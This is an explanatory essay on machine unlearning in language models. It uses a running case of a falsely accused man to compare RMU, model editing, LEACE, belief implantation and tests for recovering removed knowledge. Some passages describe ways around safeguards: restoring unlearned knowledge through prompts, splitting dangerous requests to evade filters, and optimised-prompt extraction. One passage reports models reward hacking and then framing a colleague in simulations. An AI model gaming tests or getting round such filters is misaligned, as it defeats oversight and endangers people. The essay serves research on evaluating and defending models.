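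In symbols, if *M* is the original model, *M*′ the model after unlearning, and *x* a question about the forbidden subject, then

*M*(*x*) ≈ *M*′(prompt + *x*)

Shumailov and colleagues are worried about weapons. If a model has lost the concept of a bomb but still knows chemistry, a user could describe a substance with the right properties under another name and ask how to make it. Retraining from scratch wouldn't help, since the model in this example already behaves as if it had never read about bombs. They argue that this could happen but don't measure how often it would work. How much the user must explain surely varies. A definition may be enough to restore the concept of a tiger, but someone who has to explain every difficult step of making a weapon gets little help from the model.

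In belief revision terms, a prompt temporarily adds beliefs to those the model has kept, so a tester has to separate the user's contribution from the model's. If a lender pastes one of the articles into the prompt and the model then rates Dorian a poor risk, this doesn't show that the model had retained the accusation. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests similarly re-teach the model what it was supposed to have forgotten. A fairer test would give the same prompt to a model that never had the information and compare the answers.

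Shumailov and colleagues explicitly and reasonably leave privacy out of their argument. A user who types the accusation into the prompt already knows it, so Dorian loses little when the model repeats it. With weapons, the danger comes from what the model adds to the user's description.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that companies will still need to filter prompts and answers for dangerous content. They expect filters to be imperfect too, because the same question can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another, and because an attacker can split a dangerous request into parts that look harmless. A refusal can even help the attacker, since a user who sees a model explain how to make most chemicals but decline one learns which one matters.

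## Changing what the model encodes internally

A developer can also change the numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*, which the next layer uses to compute new ones. Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations depend on the input text.

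An *internal representation* of a concept is a pattern in the model's activations that varies with the concept. The pattern is often a direction, so moving the activations one way along it corresponds to more of the concept and the other way to less.

### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from activations. To build one for fraud, a researcher could run the model on sentences about people who did and didn't commit fraud, save the activations *h* from one layer, and fit

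score = *a* · *h* + *b*

so that fraudsters score high. She could then give the model a neutral sentence about Dorian and compute his score.

A high score would show that the activations contain information that predicts fraud, but the probe may be reading something else correlated with fraud. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this imputation. Suppose again that the model rates 76 per cent of fraudsters and 20 per cent of honest people as poor credit risks. A probe that read only the credit rating would rank a random fraudster above a random honest person with probability 1/2 + (0.76 − 0.20)/2 = 0.78, counting ties as half. Dorian might then score high because of an unpaid loan. Or the activations might encode that forum users *accused* him of fraud, which the model could represent even if it thought him innocent.

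The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) points out that carrying information about a concept is necessary but not sufficient for using it, since later layers may not use it. To test whether the model does, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

### Scrambling a topic

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons, without listing every dangerous fact. Experts wrote 4,157 questions to measure this knowledge, at a cost of over $200,000. The questions cover precursors to the most dangerous information and topics close to it, so that publishing them would not help an attacker.

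Their unlearning method changes activations. In the form that became standard, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), training minimises

Loss(RMU) = mean over forget texts *x* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* · mean over retain texts *x* of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the activations at one chosen layer, and *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's activations at that layer. The vector *u* is a random unit vector that the developer chooses once and keeps fixed, *c* sets how far to push the activations, and *α* balances the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, while the second keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. For biology, the forget texts were research papers and the retain texts came from Wikipedia. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The method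 has no formal guarantee.

An early version, CUT, used a more meaningful direction, the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". It lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 on cybersecurity, no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. A linear probe trained on half of the dangerous questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half. An automated search for a prompt that would extract a dangerous answer succeeded against an original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

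Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain the gibberish in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* by analysing the ideal case, in which every token of a forbidden text has activations close to *c* · *u*. Later layers then have almost no information about the text's content, so the model becomes less confident in any particular next token and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The model is confused about the topic, which is different from no longer believing a claim. A model that had never read the virology papers would still write fluently and would get some questions right from its general knowledge of biology. If the company applied RMU to the posts about Dorian, a lender might get a rating computed from noise, but Dorian needs the rating that a stranger would get.

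Later work made the choice of direction look more important. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, added a concept's direction to the forget texts' activations, and compared this with adding a random one. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of at most *ε* with any given concept's direction with probability at least

1 − 2 · exp(−(*d* − 1)*ε*² / 2)

With *d* = 4,096 and *ε* = 0.05 this is about 99 per cent, so a random direction acts as noise. On Zephyr-7B, a random direction lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent. A direction associated with truthfulness lowered it to 28.2 per cent and raised accuracy on one test of common misconceptions from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent. A direction pointing from negative to positive sentiment reduced the share of negative sentences that the model recognised as negative from 82.5 to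 43.9 per cent, although the forget texts were about biology and hacking. There is no reason to expect retraining without those texts to have this effect. MMLU scores stayed within four points of the original in all three cases, so they would have given a developer little warning.

RMU's changes may also be easy to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to RMU pushing activations hardest along the directions in which they already vary most, and proposes pushing them along directions in which they vary less.

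### Rewriting a stored fact

*Model editing* targets a single fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the dominant approach, which dates from 2022, with the example of changing a French actress's mother tongue to English:

1. The developer supplies the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the new ending, "English".
2. The program finds the token and the layer where a change in activations most affects the ending. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
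3. It searches for activations *m* that would make the model say "English" if they appeared at that point.
4. It adjusts a matrix of weights, *W*, so that the incoming activations *k* produce *m*, while a sample of other inputs produces nearly the same output as before.

For one fact, and leaving the other inputs aside, the smallest adjustment is

Δ = (*m* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

because (*W* + Δ)*k* = *m*. Any other input *k*′ has its output shifted by (*m* − *Wk*) times *k*ᵀ*k*′ / *k*ᵀ*k*, so the edit affects it to the extent that it resembles *k*. This explains a weakness. The model reads from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether the sentence continues "is" or "is not". The edit pushes towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing can take account of the "not".

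Editing a model to give a new answer often doesn't replace the fact it encodes. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits per dataset with each of nine methods. After editing with AlphaEdit, one of the strongest, Llama-3-8B completed the sentences of one dataset with the new answer 95.6 per cent of the time, but also completed their negations with the same answer 73.1 per cent of the time. When the team edited in the negated sentence instead (for example, one ending "is not English"), the model still completed the positive sentence with the negated answer ("English") in 83.0 per cent of cases. They also asked an edited Qwen model whether the new statements were true. AlphaEdit had made it produce the new answer 86.0 per cent of the time, but it judged only 31.2 per cent of the matching statements true. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model had probably kept the old fact alongside the new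 answer.

The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because on one dataset AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 65.4 per cent of the positive sentences and only 4.2 per cent of the negated ones. But *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also found that success rates dropped sharply when researchers made many edits in sequence and tested them with ordinary question answering.

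Editing is meant to replace a belief, so the developer has to supply a new one. For Dorian it could be "gardener", which is true. A model retrained without the posts would be less likely to call him a fraudster, but it would not have learned anything new about him. If the edit works as it did on Qwen, the model may call Dorian a gardener when asked what he is, and still answer yes when asked whether he committed fraud.

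### Erasing a concept

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does have a guarantee. It takes in activations with a label for each, such as whether the person in the text committed fraud, and computes an edit that the developer inserts between layers. The weights don't change. The edit is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *S*⁻¹*PS*(*x* − *μ*)

where *x* is a list of activations and *μ* their average. *S* rotates and rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the label, and *S*⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts what is left from the original activations. Of all linear edits that prevent a linear probe from learning the label, this one changes the activations least on average.

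In two dimensions, suppose the activations for four people are as follows.

| Person | Committed fraud | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B | Yes | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| C | No | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D | No | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before the edit, the sign of the first number separates the groups. The two numbers are uncorrelated here, so LEACE only has to set the first to zero. Both groups then have the average (0, 0). Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear probe trained with a standard convex loss can do no better than give everyone the same score if and only if the groups have equal averages.

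The guarantee covers the loss but not accuracy. Someone who set a cut-off of 1.5 on the second number by hand would still classify three of the four people correctly. A curved rule could classify all four correctly, since the square of the second number is 4 for both fraudsters and 1 for the others. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example. The layers of a neural network are also nonlinear, so the model itself might recover the label. Belrose and colleagues suggest that linear erasure may be enough in practice, because networks seem to store many features linearly. They apply the edit at every layer to make recovery harder.

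He and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit, and identify a conflict that no better fitting can resolve. Suppose a bank wants activations that reveal credit risk but not fraud. If fraudsters and honest people have the same average *μ*₁ among poor risks, and the same average *μ*₀ among good risks, then the difference between all fraudsters and all honest people is

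(0.76 − 0.20) · (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

This is zero only if *μ*₁ = *μ*₀, in which case a linear probe can't learn the credit risk either. The bank has to choose between hiding fraud overall and hiding it among people with the same rating. He and colleagues found the conflict in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant equalises the averages within each diagnosis but doesn't remove what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

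LEACE doesn't suit Dorian's case because it would remove the concept of fraud from the model's representations of everyone, whereas he wants the model to stop representing him as a fraudster. Retraining without the posts would leave the concept intact, along with all the accurate information the model encodes about actual fraudsters.

### Switching off a subspace

*ESC* (Lee, Park and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents a still simpler method, Erasing Space Concept, which needs no labels and no retain set. The operator runs the forget pictures through an image classifier and collects the activations just before its final layer. A singular value decomposition then ranks directions by how strong these activations are along them. The operator deletes the strongest few and puts the remaining directions in a matrix *U*. From then on, for every picture, the classifier replaces its activations *h* with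 *UU*ᵀ*h* before the final layer.

To test what this removes, Lee and colleagues trained a new final layer on each unlearned model's activations. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, when the aim was to forget one class. SalUn is a competing method that changes the weights.

| Model | Forgotten class | Forgotten class, new final layer | Other classes, new final layer |
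|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 41.3% | 96.2% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 86.8% | 98.1% |
| Erasing Space Concept | 9.5% | 8.5% | 97.5% |

After SalUn, a new final layer could still use most of the information about the class, even though the model had apparently forgotten it completely. More surprisingly, a new layer on the retrained model recognised 41 per cent of the pictures, although that model had never been trained on the class. This is presumably because features learned from cats and horses also help with dogs. Erasing Space Concept scored more than 30 points lower than the retrained model. Lee and colleagues intend this, since they think users would not regard knowledge as gone if the model could still use it through what remains, but it goes further than removing the data requires.

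The method has no formal guarantee, and it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so anyone who holds the weights can skip the projection. It may also suit images better than text. The strongest directions in the activations for posts about Dorian would probably reflect that the posts are English sentences about a man, and deleting those directions would damage much more than the model's representation of the accusation.

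### Implanting false beliefs

Other researchers have tried the reverse, making a model believe something false, and had to find a way to tell whether it does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, or invented news from before or after the model's training data ended. The team compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and *synthetic document finetuning*, in which another model wrote 40,000 textbook pages, news articles and other documents as if the false fact were true, and the team trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

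The researchers used three measures of how deeply the model believed an implanted fact. To test generality, they gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but wasn't mentioned. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they either told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should say what it actually believed, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To examine internal representation, they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted ones.

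AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in tasks but often stopped asserting it when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly continued to assert it, and longer reasoning made almost no difference, but absurd facts were easily dislodged. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but then identified it as the error in a text.

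The probes classified most implanted claims as true, both for prompted models and for those trained on documents. So a probe can classify a claim as true even if the model abandons it under pressure. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell true from false. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the invented news from after the cutoff and three of the five items from before it. Even when a probe detects a false fact, the model may not disbelieve it, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text and the probe could be picking up on that.

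Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one small model to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the tag rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts, and to 0.86 with 10,000. The belief was weaker under push-back than one implanted by training on that fact alone. They also translated the activations in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model they were as rare for false facts as for true ones.

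*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) suggests that a model can pass such tests even when its new belief doesn't shape later learning as intended. The paper studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flawed test instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this often start misbehaving in other ways, such as framing a colleague in a simulated office. A prompt during training that calls the hacking acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed the behavioural tests of depth, including debate. But after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Documents could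 steer later learning when they created a new association, here between hacking and certain ethical views, but they failed to override the existing association between hacking and bad behaviour.

The claim implanted in this experiment was partly a value judgement, so the results might differ for facts. But removal always targets an association the model already has, which was the harder case in the experiment.

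### Turning the tests round

The same tests could check whether the accusation against Dorian is gone, but with a different standard for passing. An implanted belief passes when the model affirms it, whereas removal passes when the model neither affirms nor denies that Dorian committed fraud. A truth probe should therefore give "Dorian committed fraud" about the same score as the same sentence about an unknown man. A much lower score would mean that the model now encodes the belief that he is innocent.

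The company could test generality by asking the model for code to screen loan applicants, including Dorian, or for an estimate of his firm's legal costs. RMU might fail this test if the model returns nonsense for Dorian but would give a sensible estimate for a stranger. The company could test robustness by telling the model that its developers had trained it to hide something about Dorian. The model might guess in response to that prompt, so the company would have to try it with strangers' names too.

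Synthetic documents could themselves be a removal method. Sutradhar and Roger note that researchers have used them to overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. An isolated claim like the accusation again looks easier to overwrite than chemistry, where a false recipe might prove as brittle as the inverse cube law. The overwritten model would also produce arguments for the new claim. The models in both studies generated made-up details to support what they had learned, which is a problem when the output is about real people.

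Sutradhar and Roger also warn that one version of their model has high belief scores that are harder to trust, because they had rewarded it for not citing the tag, which was part of how they scored belief. The same problem would arise if a company trained its model until a probe detected nothing about Dorian. The company would need a different test to find out whether the accusation was gone or had only moved to where that probe couldn't detect it.

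## Testing whether the information is gone

Before a company can check whether its model has lost the accusation against Dorian, it needs a definition of "lost". Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict one. Suppose the forum users had tossed a coin to decide whether to accuse Dorian of fraud or arson. Training on the other accusation would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning removes the accusation completely, nobody who studies the final weights can do better than guess which crime the posts alleged. In symbols,

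*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the alleged crime, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning procedure. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from the remaining data, so in Dorian's case the two articles would have to go as well.

Researchers can't calculate this for billions of weights, so they test something the model computes from them, such as an answer, a probability or a list of activations. These results can't contain more information about the crime than the weights do, so if a test reveals the crime, the weights must have held it, unless the tester supplied it. A better test might still reveal the crime after another has found nothing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds no standard evaluation that reliably separates suppression from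 forgetting.

### Questions in different forms

The simplest test is to ask the model what Dorian did. This measures what users will see, so it is the right test for output suppression. It is a weak test of what the weights retain, partly because the score depends on how the tester asks.

In November 2026 Anthropic examined 23 models that had undergone unlearning to remove hacking knowledge, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The test used 1,987 four-choice questions from WMDP. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some got close to 25 per cent right, no better than guessing. Anthropic then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the four answers themselves. On this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

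Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate what a model retains. Feng and colleagues gave an unlearned model a prompt that a program had optimised to recover its knowledge of biology. The model's accuracy reached 53.9 per cent when they scored the letter it chose, but only 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer itself. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also warns that multiple-choice scores may obscure how an unlearned model performs when it writes freely.

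Rewording a question can change the result too. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on all 200 TOFU authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. A second model reworded each of the 40 questions about those authors in eight styles, and tried again when a version failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and the team counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery. AltPO, in the table, is a relative of NPO that also rewards plausible alternative answers.

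| Model | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Microsoft Research presented the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026, as evidence that information can seem forgotten and still be recoverable. The two columns contradict each other less than they seem to. A forget quality of 0.999 means only that a statistical test found no difference from the retrained model, and a test with 40 questions can miss many differences. The test also compares the probabilities of prepared answers, whereas the recovery rate depends on what the model writes.

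The recovery rates are harder to interpret because Gupta and colleagues compare them with the original model, not with one that was never trained on the two authors. Such a model would sometimes guess correctly. One of the recovered facts is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. The scoring also accepted some wrong answers. One reply said his parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and still scored 0.74. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the automatic scoring was right about seven. But luck can't explain everything, because one model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how another author's parents, an artist and a sociologist, had shaped his style.

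When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages, only 33 of the same models' 1,116 replies counted as leaks. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model may have a fact but be unable to express it in a particular language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a different model about the TOFU authors in English. Before any unlearning, it scored 93 out of 100 on English questions but only 11 on German ones. When they asked in German and told it to reply in English, the score rose by 61 points.

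For image classifiers, a tester can alter the picture instead of the question. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) say that an unlearned model has *residual knowledge* of a forgotten picture if it recognises slightly altered copies more reliably than a retrained model does. They found residual knowledge of over 7 per cent of forgotten pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset using changes too small for a person to notice, even though the unlearned and retrained models can agree on the originals. Some of this may not come from the forgotten data, since two retrained models would also disagree on some altered pictures.

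Hsu and colleagues also prove that disagreement on altered inputs is "inevitable" when inputs have many dimensions and removal is only approximate. The theorem is weaker than that word suggests. It assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the probability of disagreement that it guarantees is no more than

2*δ* / (1 − *e*^−*ε*)

With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.00001, this is about 0.02 per cent. The measured 7 per cent is much better evidence of a problem.

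### Membership inference

*Membership inference* is the attempt to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The usual clue is the loss, which is low when the model finds the example easy to predict. A careful tester compares two possibilities:

*Λ* = Pr(loss | the model trained on the example, then unlearned it) / Pr(loss | the model never trained on it)

To estimate these probabilities, the tester trains many models with the example and many without it. If the observed loss is three times as common among models trained on one of Dorian's posts as among models trained without it, *Λ* is 3 and the tester has some reason to think the post was in the training data. After exact removal the two distributions are identical, so *Λ* is always 1 and the tester can only guess.

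This makes membership inference a natural test for data removal, but only if the goal is to match a retrained model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested methods for removing one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The membership score was 81.1 per cent for the original model and 26.3 per cent for a model retrained without the class. A method called Amnesiac scored 4.2 per cent. Many papers treat a lower score as better and would rank this result above retraining, but excessive suppression can also reveal training data.

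An attacker's average accuracy can hide the risk to the most exposed people. Suppose he can identify 10 of 1,000 people with certainty and guesses the rest by coin toss. He is right 50.5 per cent of the time, which looks harmless, yet ten people have lost their privacy. According to a summary by martinyeung (2026), Naderloui and colleagues dealt with this by testing the most strongly memorised examples separately. With a small language model, they identified up to 54 per cent of unlearned snippets while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of unseen ones. Dorian may be among the people most at risk because his name is rare.

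Membership inference works poorly on the original training data of large language models. Mou, in a Stanford student paper, says this is because the data contains trillions of words and the model is usually trained on each text only once. She expects the method to work better after unlearning, because unlearning involves running the model over a small forget set many times.

The test checks whether particular examples were in the training data, not whether the model still encodes the claims in them. Deeb and Roger reject it for dangerous knowledge because it doesn't matter whether a given paper on viruses was in the training data if the model contains the knowledge needed to make a virus. For a patient whose record is in a clinic's dataset, however, the record's presence there may be all that needs to stay secret. Dorian's case is closer to that of dangerous knowledge, because a model could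 lose every trace of the posts' wording and still encode the claim that he is a fraudster.

### Same answers, different contents

Two models can give identical answers but retain different information, because answers depend only on the activations that later layers use. Suppose an activation *z* encodes the accusation against Dorian, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight *w* to get its contribution to the score for "fraud". In the original model, *z* = 2 and *w* = 3, so the contribution is 6. One way to remove it is to set *w* to zero. A retrained model, which never learned the accusation, has *z* = 0. The contribution is zero in both models, so no question could distinguish them. But restoring *w* brings the accusation back only in the edited model, because *z* is still 2 there and 0 in the retrained one.

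Yong and colleagues prove the general point for classifiers, and measured how far it applies in practice. They compared the activations just before the final layer of each unlearned model with those of ten models retrained without the class. Their main measure is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ · ‖*YY*ᵀ‖)

where each row of *X* holds one model's activations for one picture, and *Y* holds the other model's activations for the same pictures. *XX*ᵀ lists how alike every pair of pictures is inside the first model. CKA is therefore close to 1 when both models treat the same pictures as alike, even if they use different activations to do so.

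Retrained models differ among themselves, so Yong and colleagues used the spread among the ten retrained models as the standard for comparison. On pictures of the forgotten class, their CKA with one another was mostly between 0.78 and 0.84. An eleventh retrained model, held out as a check, scored 0.80, while the original model scored 0.58. Selective Synaptic Dampening reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero but raised CKA only to 0.60, so by this measure the model's internal state was barely closer to that of a retrained model. All seven unlearning methods fell outside the retrained models' range on the forgotten class.

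However, damage as well as hidden knowledge can make a model's activations differ from those of a retrained model. Amnesiac scored 0.09, further from retraining than the original model, but when Yong and colleagues later tried to reteach the class from a few pictures, only the Amnesiac models failed to recover it.

An audit that measures information directly could avoid this confusion. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, draw on a branch of mathematics that divides up what two sources reveal about a third thing. If *A* is the activations before unlearning, *B* the activations after it and *Y* the secret, then

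*I*(*Y*; *A*, *B*) = shared + only in *A* + only in *B* + only in both together

Suppose the crime is equally likely to be fraud or arson, so knowing which it was carries one bit of information. If the original activations reveal the crime with certainty, and the unlearned ones allow a guess that is right nine times out of ten, the unlearned activations carry 0.53 bits. They share all of this with the original activations, and the other 0.47 bits are gone. Asking the model questions might not have revealed any of the shared information. An auditor would still need to know how much of it a retrained model carries to decide whether data removal failed, since the articles can supply some of it.

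Such measurements only work if the activations are readable. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models unlearned with RMU, yet people have extracted the same knowledge from those models by other means. RMU scrambles the activations that the probe reads, but the weights that once produced the knowledge may be largely intact.

### Retraining on other forgotten facts

A relearning test goes further than a probe because it changes the weights. The crudest version trains the model briefly on the forgotten material and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger object that this lacks a baseline. If the accusation against Dorian returns after ten steps of training on the posts, the information may still have been in the weights, or the model may have learned it again from the posts.

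They avoid this by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others. In the example above, suppose unlearning has set a single weight *w* to zero, which stopped the model from accusing hundreds of people, including Dorian, each with their own *z*. Training on accusations against the others raises *w* again, so the model also accuses Dorian, even though the new training data doesn't mention him. If his *z* were zero, restoring *w* would not bring back the accusation against him.

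The argument requires the facts to be independent. If the model relearns that a court banned Dorian from his trade, it could infer the fraud, and the test would count an inference as a memory. Deeb and Roger therefore looked for facts that reveal little about one another. They used the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from unrelated subjects, and a version of WMDP without its overlapping questions. As a fourth set they invented random birthdays for random names. For each set they trained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They calculated

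Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The experiments tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model gets 80 per cent right on four-choice questions, a model that knows nothing would get about 25 per cent right by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 31 per cent.

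Deeb and Roger measured how much the test itself adds to accuracy on the birthdays by running the same retraining on a model that had never seen any of them. That model got at most 31.2 per cent right. They couldn't do the same for the historical dates, because nobody has a version of Llama 3 trained without text about the twentieth century. Knowing when some events happened does help a model guess the dates of others, but that alone seems unlikely to produce 88 per cent accuracy.

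RMU again left most of the birthdays recoverable, but this time the other two methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is about the rate expected for a model that never learned them. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

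In one experiment, researchers taught a model people's birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so that the information was still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, close to the level of a model that had never seen them. Retraining the model on other birthdays raised it back to 83 per cent. Testing the model only by asking questions before this retraining would have wrongly suggested that the information was gone.

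Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test has limits. If unlearning silenced each fact through a different weight, restoring some of those weights would not bring back the other facts. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which can't easily be split into independent parts. And it is better suited to evaluating an unlearning method than to checking a single removal request. A company that had removed accusations against 500 people could retrain the model on 400 of those accusations and check whether the other 100 returned, but if it had removed only Dorian's case, it would have nothing to retrain on.

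### Tests that supply the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that in many recovery tests, the model learns from the test itself what it appears to have retained. They wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on some of them. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors, even though it could not have had any information about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option. A researcher running a relearning test on TOFU could mistake the effect of these patterns for recovered memories.

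Optimised prompts raise the same doubt. Feng and colleagues examined an attack by Łucki and colleagues, in which a program chooses 100 tokens to put before every question. With about 32,000 possible tokens, such a prompt can hold

100 · log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The test had nearly 1,300 four-choice questions, and the attack got about 55 per cent right. Each answer takes two bits to write down, so that many correct answers take roughly 1,300 · 2 · 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prompt could in principle have contained them all, but the program had worked with fewer than ten of the questions, so the prompt is unlikely to have spelled out the answers to the others.

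In a second, more worrying experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the answers to the whole test, optimised a prompt on it using seven questions, and gave that prompt to an ordinary copy of the model. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. The copy may also have known some of the answers already and needed help choosing the right letters. Either way, the rise has nothing to do with unlearning, because neither model had undergone it.

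Soft tokens are lists of numbers that a tester feeds to a model in place of words. A program can adjust them far more finely than it can choose words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that attacks using soft tokens can draw any information from a model, so a successful attack on an unlearned model doesn't show what that model retained.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. A test should add as little information as possible, and testers should state how much they allowed. A test should also cover the ways people will use the model, including free writing. As a strict check, they recommend the *adversarial compression ratio*, the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. If a 20-token prompt makes the model reproduce a 100-token passage, the ratio is 5, and most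 of the passage must have come from the model. A low ratio is weak evidence that the information is gone, since a model can know what a book says without being able to recite it.

The objection is serious for tests that train on the forget set or search for long prompts, but it isn't a general defence of the unlearning methods. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Łucki and colleagues, in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent, and training on just five texts from the retain set then raised it to 62.4 per cent. Those texts were on other subjects and couldn't have taught the model that much biology.

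Some tests supply even less information. Xiang and colleagues trained their models to answer "I don't know" about certain TOFU authors, then estimated the general change this had made to the activations. They calculated it from a separate run that unlearned different authors, so it contained no facts about the ones they tested. Reversing the change recovered 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in one model, Qwen, and 90 per cent in another, Gemma. Random changes of the same size recovered far less. These figures are upper limits, because the team picked the settings that worked best on the forgotten questions. But they chose only two settings, how strongly to reverse the change and in how many layers, and these are too few to have supplied the biographies of two authors.

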